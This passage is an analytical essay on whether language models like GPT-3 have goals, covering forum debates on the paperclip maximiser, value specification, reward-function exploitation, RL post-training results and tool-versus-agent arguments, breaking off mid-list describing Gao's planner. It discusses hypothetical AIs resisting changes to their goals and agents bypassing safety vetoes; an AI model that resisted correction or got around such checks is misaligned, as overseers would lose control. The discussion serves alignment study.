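Bostrom treated resistance to new goals as a special case of instrumental convergence. An AI might have the final goal of making paperclips, while its owners want to change that goal to making staples. The AI predicts that it will make a million paperclips if they leave it alone and none if they succeed. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it prefers to stop them, even if it would be happy making staples afterwards. The argument assumes that the AI has a final goal, can foresee what a change would do, and chooses between futures by its present goal.

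John Maxwell, who had worried about planning inside GPT, claimed in 2020 that this argument would fail for later GPT models, which he expected not to resist attempts to change their motivations. His main opponent, a LessWrong user called dxu, agreed, but said the main reason was that GPT-like systems had no motivational system to change. Writers had been discussing tool AI for years, and dxu did not see what GPT-3 added.

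This concession matters because a system that lets its makers correct it is much safer to experiment with. But a system with no goal to defend also has no goal to correct. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a forum post written after GPT-3 came out, raises this difficulty and asks whether anyone could give such a system a final goal at all.

Its writer contrasted GPT-3 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo is trained only to play Go better, so its designers choose its goal when they choose what to train for. GPT-3's training instead builds a model of language. If its designers want it always to portray humans favourably, they cannot specify this before training, because the network has no concept of a human yet. They also cannot write it in afterwards, because nobody understands how the 175 billion parameters work together. They can only apply what the writer called pressures, such as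 a filter that blocks certain negative words near the word "human". Pressures work most of the time, much as hunger usually makes people eat.

The writer had low confidence in this claim, which understates what developers can do. They can train a finished network further on examples of the behaviour they want without understanding its parameters. But this is also a pressure in the writer's sense, because good behaviour on the examples does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The writer therefore reverses the usual argument, reasoning that a designer who cannot install the goal of maximising paperclips cannot install the goal of being good to people either.

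### Is this the end of the paperclip maximiser?

In Bostrom's best-known example, a paperclip factory gives a superintelligent AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The premises are that people give the AI a goal, the goal omits most of what they care about, the AI pursues it without limit, and it is powerful enough to succeed.

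In 2020 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that GPT-3 might make the paperclip maximiser scenario obsolete. The contributor defined a paperclip maximiser as a powerful AI that pursues its goal without a good model of human psychology, intentions and ethics, and so causes disasters nobody wanted. GPT-3 was already very good at imitating people in writing, including their jokes, and the contributor thought developers might be able to simulate common sense and ethical judgement in much the same way. An AI could then consult a simulated person, or a panel of them, before doing anything drastic. For example, it might ask whether Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips, and learn that he would not.

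The idea is attractive because nobody would first have to write down a complete theory of ethics, which the contributor suspected was impossible. The simulated judges might veto terrible actions, though they would not always find the best one.

The only commenter thought the contributor had misunderstood the scenario. In the versions the commenter knew, the AI has a model of what people want but no willingness to act on it, and nobody knows how to program that willingness. The commenter quoted a phrase from earlier debates: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." The commenter still had some sympathy for the proposal. If imitating human language turned out to be easier for AI than other tasks, safety schemes that use imitated humans would look comparatively promising.

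The two of them were describing different failures. A good model of people would fix an AI that makes everything into paperclips because it doesn't know that people would object. But if the AI knows and carries on anyway, a better model of people may only help it get around them. The contributor's plan partly addresses this second failure, because the simulated judges can veto the AI's actions whether or not it cares what they think. The plan then depends on the AI being unable to bypass the veto or find actions that the judges approve by mistake.

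### Maxwell and dxu

The same disagreement came up that year, at much greater length, in comments on a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Maxwell complained that arguments for AI risk were shifting. As he remembered it, the key argument had once been that human values are extremely complicated, that no intelligent system would come to share them naturally, and that AI would therefore be very hard to make safe. He thought that GPT had done a lot to undermine this argument, and that nobody seemed to have noticed.

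He claimed it was easy to extrapolate from GPT-3 to a future GPT that basically understood human values, though he did not claim that GPT-3 itself did. He also thought that very capable tool AIs now looked more plausible, looked easier to build than agents, and would be able to solve the value-loading problem (getting an AI to pursue what humans value).

According to dxu, the argument that values are fragile had never relied on AI being unable to understand them. The difficulty was getting an arbitrarily intelligent agent to act in a way that preserved them. In dxu's comparison, modelling values is like a prediction task, and getting an agent to act on them is like a reinforcement learning task. GPT-3 was evidence only about the prediction task.

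Maxwell answered by quoting a passage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about how designers could make an AI adopt a human value "as its final goal". Bostrom presents this as a problem of timing. Before an AI becomes intelligent, it may not be able to understand or even represent what humans value. If its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to resist them and will have instrumental reasons to do so.

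Both dxu and Maxwell could find support in this. Bostrom did rely partly on an AI's failure to understand, so dxu's "never" is too strong if it covers him. But he said only that an unintelligent agent might fail to understand, and he expected the failure to be temporary. His goal, as dxu insisted, was to get the agent to pursue the value. Maxwell's strongest point is that if an AI can represent human values well before it can resist correction, there is a period in which its makers can try to install those values. Bostrom's dilemma had left no such period, although the makers still need a method of installing the values.

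Maxwell suggested that anyone who can solve the prediction task can probably use the solution to create a reward function for reinforcement learning. The predictor scores how well each outcome fits human values, and the agent learns to bring about outcomes with high scores.

An agent that searches for plans with high scores can find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose an agent considers a million plans, of which 1,000 are good, and the predictor approves all the good plans and one in every thousand bad ones. It approves 1,000 good plans and 999 bad ones. The predictor has judged 99.9 per cent of the plans correctly, but if the agent picks an approved plan at random, the chance that it is bad is almost one half. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score could do even worse, if some bad plans look better to the predictor than any good plan. A model can therefore be excellent at answering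 questions about ethics and still be a poor target for a powerful search.

Wentworth argued that the mistakes would not go away as models improved. He granted that a good enough predictor would contain human values somewhere, just as a complete physical simulation of some people would contain theirs, but the hard part was picking them out. For example, a system trained to label photographs of koalas could, with enough computing power, predict the labels better by modelling the whole process that produces them, including the labellers' errors, than by using the concept of a koala. With human values, the corresponding difference is between satisfying people's values and getting people to report that their values are satisfied.

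Maxwell replied that two models that label every koala correctly score equally well, so training need not favour the one that models the labellers. Designers could also keep several different notions of human values and act only where they all agree. He thought locating human values might be harder than recognising a koala, but only by degree. Existing systems already do something similar when they use their knowledge of one task to learn another. For example, a network that can tell other animals apart quickly learns to recognise koalas.

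dxu added that people's writing about ethics is confused and gives the phrase "human values" no consistent meaning. Maxwell suggested using the verdicts of a committee of famous moral philosophers instead. Wentworth objected that this was only a proxy, and Maxwell accused him of rejecting a good option because it wasn't perfect. Wentworth answered that he would not trust even a benevolent human with nuclear weapons unless a second person held another key, and that a powerful AI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

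By then they were arguing about how much safety to demand. Maxwell considered this a retreat, because he had offered simple ways to build a helpful AI and the answer had changed from "this is very hard" to "this must not fail". Wentworth thought his position had not changed. He compared the problem to designing a simple wooden bridge, which anyone can draw but which will fail at some unknown length.

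### Barnett's missing middle

Three years later GPT-4 gave better answers to ethical questions than GPT-3 had, and the argument started again. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, tried to find a claim between Maxwell's and dxu's. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in particular Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Barnett distinguished three achievements:

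- An AI *understands* human values if it has an accurate model of them, although it might lie about them or stay silent.
- People have *identified* human values if they have a function they can actually use to find out how good any outcome is.
- An AI *cares* about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he also remembered its researchers saying that identification would be hard. Yudkowsky had written a parable in which a man asks a magical device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He said the problem was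 that Mickey's objective left out most of what Mickey cared about, which is a failure of identification.

According to Barnett, GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this part of the problem at about the level of an ordinary person. It usually did what people meant, not what they literally said, and it could tell people which outcomes were good. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes, only that one of two difficulties had turned out smaller than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should therefore be somewhat more optimistic.

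Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had always distinguished forming accurate beliefs, which is theoretically straightforward, from shaping preferences, which is not. He said he had stressed the complexity of human wishes partly because getting anything into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and is harder and more dangerous when what is being instilled is complex than when it is a single bit. Barnett answered that he had not accused anyone of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

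Another reader summarized the two positions in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target that training will not hit by luck, while Barnett holds that the target can now be described very briefly, because a program can call GPT and ask it what is good.

A critic objected that a program can also dial a random telephone number and ask a stranger what is good, and that this instruction is just as short as asking a language model, yet nobody thinks it solves any part of the problem. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slow, doesn't know the context and may be much less intelligent than the AI that is asking, whereas developers could build a language model into a larger system and give it access to all the system's information. The defenders are right about speed and context,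 but a faster and better-informed adviser does not answer the critic's question of what would make the system act on the advice.

Some commenters questioned whether anyone could say that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences rather than having them. One asked what evidence would distinguish the two, and suggested that developers' success in changing a model's behaviour might be evidence about its motivations. Another accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, meaning that they care about nothing that conflicts with this concern, extend it correctly to new situations, and keep it under much stronger optimisation. This commenter would be more hopeful if developers could, without relying on extra filters, build models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules.

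Yudkowsky also said he would not want a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather instil concepts such as corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction), which he thought were missing from the training text because humans do not have such values. A commenter replied that people write about these ideas, so a model can learn them too.

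### Second looks, to 2026

About a year later Barnett still held his view but regretted his careless wording, so he restated the claim without relying on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected designers to give a general AI a specific, subtly wrong goal, which the AI would pursue to its logical extreme. Large language models do not generally behave like this. His point was that their actual behaviour usually matches what the user meant, not just that they understand English.

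Other readers assessed the post for the forum's annual review, whose results came out in February 2025. One thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023 and found this hard to admit. This reviewer said that people in 2007 believed only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first. By 2023 they had a model that could do this approximately, without killing anyone. Another reviewer called the post extremely important but badly executed, because the discussion had failed to explain why some experts still thought alignment was very difficult and others thought it was fairly easy.

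In 2026 Thorstad used language models to argue against the claim that designers will misspecify an AI's goals disastrously. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. He concluded that we cannot assume future systems will need such crude instructions or follow them so crudely. He also argued that misplaced goals become less likely as systems meet a wider range of situations. The standard examples come from very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

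The GPT-4o exchange is good evidence that the model recognises what is wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what a superintelligent agent would do. Describing a decision differs from making one, and a model that had only learned to predict how decent people answer such questions would have given the same reply. Yudkowsky and dxu would have expected that reply. Barnett's evidence is somewhat better because he relied on what models do when given instructions, though mostly on tasks with little at stake.

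These results are also hard to use in defence of pure predictors, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o to follow instructions after their next-token training. Their helpful behaviour is encouraging for Maxwell because it shows that developers can get a model to act on some of what it has learned about people, but it does not show that training on prediction alone would have been enough. The dispute has still narrowed since 2020. Few people now doubt that a model can represent ordinary human values before it becomes superintelligent, and the argument is mainly about whether developers can make a much more powerful system act on those values reliably.

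### Dangers the claimants accepted

The people who thought these arguments did not apply to text predictors still saw other dangers. Maxwell accepted that competition might push people to misuse a tool in agent-like ways, and he hoped OpenAI would keep future versions of GPT to itself. The commenter who compared GPT-3 to a graphing calculator was also worried mainly about what people would do with the model.

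The older arguments apply again to agents built from a predictor, and some safety proposals involve building one. Maxwell's scheme uses the predictor as a reward function for a reinforcement learner, which then has the kind of reward over outcomes that Turner and colleagues' theorems require. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor imagined simulated people inside a system that chooses actions and carries them out. In both schemes, the predictor supplies judgement to another part of the system that pursues goals, and what that part will do remains an open question.

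People might also hand power to an AI that never sought it. One participant in the debate about Shah's post thought it made little difference whether an AI carried out its plans itself or a human did so for it. A human who blindly follows a plan they cannot understand has in effect become an extension of the AI. This could happen without instrumental convergence, since people could come to rely on a predictor because its advice was usually good. Wentworth's worry about a single person with nuclear weapons also applies, because he assumed the person was benevolent and was worried about how much damage a mistake could do.

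## Were GPT-2 and GPT-3 capable enough to support the conclusion?

Even if text predictors have no goals, GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have been too weak to show that broad competence doesn't require agency. A pocket calculator has no goals either, but that isn't evidence that an AI could run a company without them. To support the claim, a model has to do well at tasks that people had some reason to think required agency.

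How far GPT-3 should have changed someone's mind therefore depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that in 2018 two people both gave even odds on whether highly capable AI has to be an agent. The first thought that, even if it does, there was a 90 per cent chance that developers could build something as good as GPT-3 without agency. The second expected translation and conversation to need agency already, and put this chance at 20 per cent. If agency is never necessary, the chance is 100 per cent. Taking for granted that GPT-3 is not an agent, Bayes' rule gives

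P(agency is unnecessary | GPT-3) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5c)

where c is 0.9 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. The first person's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.53, and the second's to 0.83. GPT-3 was strong evidence against the view that its own tasks required agency, and weak evidence about anything much harder.

### What GPT-3 could not do

Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's failures along with its successes. With solved examples in the prompt, it got 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit additions and subtractions right and 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications. It solved 21 per cent of problems that combine two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Given a word spelled backwards, it recovered the original less than 1 per cent of the time.

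It was also bad at comparing two pieces of text. In one test, the model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. In others, it has to decide whether one statement follows from another, as "Maria once owned a car" follows from "Maria sold her car". The hardest of these, ANLI, has three rounds of questions selected to be difficult for language models. The model has to decide whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

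| Test (per cent correct) | GPT-3, with examples | Guessing | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning? | 49.4 | 50 | 76.1 |
| Does it follow? (standard set) | 69.0 | 50 | 92.5 |
| Does it follow? (ANLI, round 1) | 36.8 | 33.3 | 73.8 |
| Does it follow? (ANLI, round 2) | 34.0 | 33.3 | 50.7 |
| Does it follow? (ANLI, round 3) | 40.2 | 33.3 | 48.3 |

Smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance on ANLI, so Brown and colleagues took the full model's result in round 3 as a first sign of progress. They also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and that it sometimes contradicted itself in long passages.

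Several of these failures may have causes unrelated to goals. GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out a word's spelling before reversing it. Brown and colleagues suspected that it compared sentences badly because it processes text in only one direction. A network with a different design might do better at both tasks without being more of an agent.

The trouble with long passages matters more here. Writers on AI risk worried about systems that could carry out a research programme or take over an organisation, which takes months of consistent effort. Most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper take a person seconds or minutes, so they could not show whether a system without goals can do long jobs, where one would most expect goals to help.

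### Fluency on autopilot

Sarah Constantin doubted that GPT-2's fluency showed much reasoning. For her 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she read samples OpenAI had chosen to show the model at its best. They looked entirely normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she found unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, a fantasy story in which the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk, and scientists who reconstruct John F. Kennedy's brain using a sample from his upper chest. Some of her acquaintances noticed nothing wrong even when they were looking for mistakes.

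Constantin concluded that OpenAI could now pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot", and she thought people often write on autopilot too. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that his typical student learns which words go together but not the concepts behind them, and so usually gets a question wrong when the word associations and the concepts point to different answers. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. She inferred that a convincing style does not require the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense. She hypothesised that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not deliberate reasoning.

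Several readers objected that they could usually tell from conversation how intelligent someone was. Constantin agreed that her experience might be unusual, perhaps because other people ask more probing questions than she does. This weakens her claim about people, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was more capable, since its mistakes became obvious as soon as someone paid attention.

Her argument also applies to one of GPT-3's most striking results, that readers could barely tell its short news articles from human ones, because some readers may have been skimming. Arithmetic is a better test of competence, because a wrong sum is wrong however fluently the model writes it. GPT-3 was good at arithmetic only with small numbers.

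### The comparison with Deep Blue

Richard Ngo, who had proposed the six marks of agency, also doubted that GPT-3's skill with language revealed much about general intelligence. In a forum discussion, he compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo and with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at a superhuman level without being able to reason, although people used to think this would require something like general intelligence. Optimising a system for chess is therefore evidently not enough to produce general intelligence. GPT-3 did very well on language while arguably still being unable to reason, so Ngo considered it the same type of evidence about text prediction, though significantly weaker.

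If this is right, GPT-3 shows that language takes less general intelligence than people had supposed, which does not imply that general intelligence takes less agency than they had supposed.

Steven Byrnes blamed the network's design instead. He thought GPT-3 had shown that a system can learn a wide range of human-like concepts from text alone, and that a better kind of network trained on the same prediction task might become a general AI. He suspected that reasoning requires a system to construct and compare explanations while running, and that no transformer does this, whatever its size. But he described his reasons as a hazy tangle of ideas. Ngo replied that what a system learns comes mainly from its environment, so if predicting text does not require reasoning, a better network trained on that task will not learn to reason either. Rohin Shah mostly agreed with Ngo, but did not rule out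 that larger transformers might start to reason.

The disagreement matters for agency because Byrnes's view would allow general AI to come from prediction alone. On Ngo's view, developers might need a more demanding environment, and he took seriously the argument that humans became generally intelligent by pursuing goals in one.

A program can play perfect chess and be useless at everything else, but people write about almost everything they do, so predicting text perfectly might require most human abilities, as Gwern Branwen had argued. The forum essay *larger language models may disappoint you* calls this the premise that language modelling is "AGI-complete". It found little evidence on whether the loss would keep falling far enough for that as models grew, or stop earlier because the remaining patterns were too hard to learn.

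### Writing that no human could produce

In July 2020 John Wentworth argued that a predictor might have an ability and still not show it. GPT continues a text as people would, so a good prompt is one that, if it began a real document, would probably be followed by what the user wants.

Prompting becomes difficult when no human could write the answer. Wentworth's example was a workable explanation of a cheap fusion generator. Documents that claim to contain one are generally written by cranks, so an accurate model will write like a crank if the prompt announces such an explanation. He considered a cleverer prompt, with headings such as "electric motor" and "water pump", a description under each, and "fusion generator" as the last heading. This might work, or the model might produce technobabble from science fiction, depending on which is more likely in human writing. A more accurate model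 would not fix the problem, since it would only be better at predicting what people write.

Wentworth's argument implies a limit on what a pure predictor can show about whether AI needs agency, though he was not discussing that question. A model that stays close to what people could write is some evidence that human-level competence does not need goals. It is much weaker evidence about superhuman competence, which was the main subject of the arguments about AI risk.

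John Maxwell asked why, if a mimic cannot easily do what humans can't, anyone should expect the abilities of such models to exceed ours in the first place. The best sense he could make of the argument was that a model picks up superhuman knowledge by accident during training, then learns to conceal it where the text shows that people are ignorant. He suggested several remedies:

- Train the model only on textbooks, or give them more weight.
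- Replace every "we don't yet know X" in the training text with a remark that a more advanced textbook covers X.
- Begin the prompt like a university press release announcing an important discovery about X.
- Write in the prompt that Google has released an extremely advanced AI that shares human values, and let the model continue with that AI's answer.

The last two remedies still have the problem Wentworth originally raised. To predict a document accurately, a model has to account for who really writes documents like it. In 2020 anyone quoting a superhuman AI from Google was writing fiction, so the likely continuation was whatever a novelist would have made up.

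Wentworth thought a mimic could exceed any individual in breadth, since it learns from many people with different abilities. GPT-3 might already translate fluently between more languages than any one person can. Another commenter reported getting it to write a Japanese poem about an imaginary ancient language model, translate the poem into Chinese, Hungarian and Swahili, and add notes on style and history. The commenter doubted that any human knew enough to do this, and found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt presented the work as a collaboration between several people. Few readers could judge the quality of all four versions, but the example shows how a predictor can combine knowledge that no single writer had, though not that it can discover something no writer knew.

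Others thought the limit came from prompting. One commenter guessed that within a year OpenAI would find a much better way to access what GPT-3 had learned. Maxwell thought text completion was just a feature of OpenAI's product, and that the company could instead let users supply examples of inputs with correct outputs. Wentworth's argument is therefore mainly about prompting a pure predictor. Developers may get better results from the same network by training it further.

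### What reinforcement learning added

Developers trained later models further after they had learned to predict text, so it is hard to tell how much of those models' ability came from prediction. The most informative experiments compare one base model's scores before and after reinforcement learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran such an experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. It started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the model on good example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. Fixed rules rewarded the model for using the required format and for giving a correct answer, which a program could check by comparing it with the known solution or by running code.

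DeepSeek's training method has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. Answer i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer scores about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem.

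*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. The score reached 86.7 per cent, or 26 of the 30 problems, with majority voting, in which the model answers each problem many times and the testers count only its most common answer.

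Reinforcement learning produced the rise of 55 points, but prediction deserves credit for more than the first 15.6. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning worked because next-token training had already produced a model that occasionally solved such problems. That model was already well beyond GPT-3, which got most two-digit multiplications wrong. However, web text from the 2020s includes writing by other AI models, some of them trained with rewards, so some of a recent base model's ability may come from methods other than predicting human text.

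Brown and colleagues had anticipated one reason why rewards would help. Next-token training weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. It may penalize a mistake in the crucial digit of an answer no more than an unexpected adjective in the introduction, whereas a reward for the correct answer depends entirely on that digit.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's finished product, R1, scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2 per cent. This comparison is less useful for separating the effects of the two kinds of training, because DeepSeek made R1 by alternating between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. It did this partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages.

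DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate the larger model's written reasoning. These models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, and two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematical and coding tasks. Imitating written solutions is a form of prediction, so a predictor can acquire abilities that another system first developed through rewards. This qualifies Wentworth's argument, because how good a mimic can become depends on the source of its training text, which can now be another model instead of a human.

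### One attempt or a hundred

In 2025 Yue and co-authors reported that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both are allowed many attempts at each problem. In this kind of test, a model gets credit for a problem if at least one attempt succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

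Imagine a test with 100 problems. The base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other ten. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 70 of the 90 and never solves the other 30 on the test.

| Attempts per problem | Base model: problems solved, on average | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 70 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 70 |
| 30 | 70.7 | 70 |
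| 100 | 89.5 | 70 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems. In this invented case, reinforcement learning made 70 solutions reliable, lost 20, and added none.

If real models behave like this, most of their competence comes from prediction, and rewards mainly make them choose well among solutions they could already write. That would partly support the claim that competence does not require agency, but somebody still has to recognise the right answer among a hundred attempts. This is easy on a test with an answer key and very hard when the attempts are designs for a fusion generator.

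Other studies from 2025 and 2026 dispute the finding, and this kind of test can mislead because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the right one at least once. Testers who allow that many attempts would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

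The result may also depend on how long the reinforcement learning lasts. Once a model reliably solves easier problems, it may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and those successes then earn rewards too. As this repeats, the model might learn to solve problems that the base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. A comparison after only brief training might not show this effect.

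Even if rewards add new abilities, they don't necessarily give the model goals in the world. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the text of its answers, not on what anyone did with them. But they graded whole answers by their results, which next-token training never does, so Byrnes's prediction-based safety argument doesn't cover such a model. The leading systems of 2026 are not pure predictors either, so nobody can credit their scores to prediction alone.

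### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report with reader comments on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their reasoning. They used a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and proposed judging AI systems as we judge other people, by their conversation and problem-solving.

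Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. By their account, the leading language models had reached the first two.

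Some critics thought the conclusion depended on loose definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, he wrote, a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything a person might type, but only the people who had filled it in would be intelligent. He thought such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but that language models prove a much smaller unintelligent system can produce generally good answers.

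Maudlin's objection does not undermine the claim that capability can exist without agency. A look-up table has no goals and makes no plans, so if one could answer every question usefully, capability in the sense that matters for AI risk would not even require intelligence. But the table shows only that this is possible in principle, because nobody could build it, and whoever filled it in might need goals to find the answers.

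Chen and his co-authors agreed that present language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do". Even coding agents, which can write features and fix bugs on their own, typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they argued that autonomy, though it matters for moral responsibility, is not required for intelligence. They compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

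Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this answer much too quick. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. Language models would then not qualify because they lack agency, and the comparison with an oracle gives no reason to reject this view. Conner is right that the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. But his definition makes agency part of general intelligence, so accepting it would settle the question by definition. It would still leave open how many difficult tasks a system without agency could do.

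The reply about the oracle also concerns only initiative, which is narrower than agency. A locksmith who works only when a customer calls doesn't choose her own jobs, but she still has goals, because she picks each step of a job for its effect on the lock. A coding agent behaves in much the same way when it receives one instruction, tries a repair, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. A user's having triggered the task doesn't show that the system lacks agency while carrying it out, so the most capable systems of 2026 are poor examples of intelligence without agency.

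## Does a model without goals stay that way when people use it?

Gwern Branwen recalls that it took someone only a few weeks in 2020 to connect GPT-3 to a computer's command line and try to make it run on its own. The attempt changed none of the model's weights. If it had worked well, the whole system would have had a goal, even though the network it used for reasoning had none.

### Why users might prefer agents

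Branwen had expected something similar in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began before GPT-3 came out. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI should only supply information. Branwen argued that agents would beat such tools commercially and would also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument starts with the person who approves each action. If that person takes up a share h of the time per decision, and engineers make the machine's share s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

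1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the person takes half the time (h = 1/2), a machine that is ten times faster makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can more than double the speed while the person remains. A rival who also removes the person makes the process 20 times faster. Removing the person may not reduce quality much. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Branwen added that people mostly want results, not advice. For example, someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather already be at the destination.

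Branwen's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature a compound breaks down, and the answer lies in a range of 1,024 degrees. A program that receives measurements at random temperatures will need about a thousand of them. A program that picks each temperature can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. Some data would almost never turn up without such choices. A robot arm moving at random, for example, makes practically no successful grips to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so given enough data to learn when to do that, it should never do worse than a tool.

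Much of this relies on a very broad idea of agency. Branwen counted a network's use of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier parts of a text a transformer draws on, as a kind of action. GPT-3 uses attention in every layer, but that doesn't give it a goal. The chemist's program also makes choices, but only to reduce its own uncertainty, and engineers could move that step into a separate routine without changing the predictor. The robot arm and AlphaGo are better evidence for him, because both need a system that tries things and learns from the results.

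John Maxwell objected that the argument shows a pressure on people to misuse tools, not that agency arises by itself. This is fair, but it doesn't refute the commercial argument. One forum participant suggested there is an opposing pressure because nobody wants power they can't control, but that only restrains developers who expect to lose control.

### Asking for text in which things go well

After seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, Branwen came to think that tools and agents were harder to separate than he had supposed. Until then, he had regarded the danger of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical. In his view, learning to imitate people who plan is a kind of reinforcement learning from records of their behaviour. A sceptic remarked that language models show surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that alignment theorists had not predicted this. Branwen answered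 that the models show an enormous amount of agency and produce plans even when nobody asks for them.

His example of how imitation can serve a goal is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from records that include the rewards that followed. To get good actions, a user asks it to continue a record in which the reward is high. The same trick works in principle with an ordinary text predictor. Suppose that 80 per cent of customers who want a refund send a polite email, which works 20 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent send a legal threat, which works 60 per cent of the time. A user who prompts an accurate predictor with "Here is the message that got me my refund" will get a threat with probability

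P(threat | refund) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

Without the mention of success, the probability would be 0.2. Nobody has rewarded the model for anything, and it is still only matching frequencies, but the target in the prompt has moved its output toward what works. The effect is limited, since the model still writes the less effective polite email more than half the time and will hardly ever write something no customer would send. A system that chose the most effective email would send the threat every time.

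### Gao's paperclip planner

Later in 2020 Leo Gao described how to build that second kind of system around a language model. He agreed that GPT-3 by itself could not follow goals, and compared it to AlphaGo and Deep Blue, which were also not going to turn the Earth into paperclips. But a game-playing program models only a board, while text contains information about practically everything. Gao reasoned that a model that predicts text well enough must contain a model of the world, which anyone can use by asking what happens next.

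A world model isn't an agent, so his design adds the missing parts:

1. A person states a goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible.
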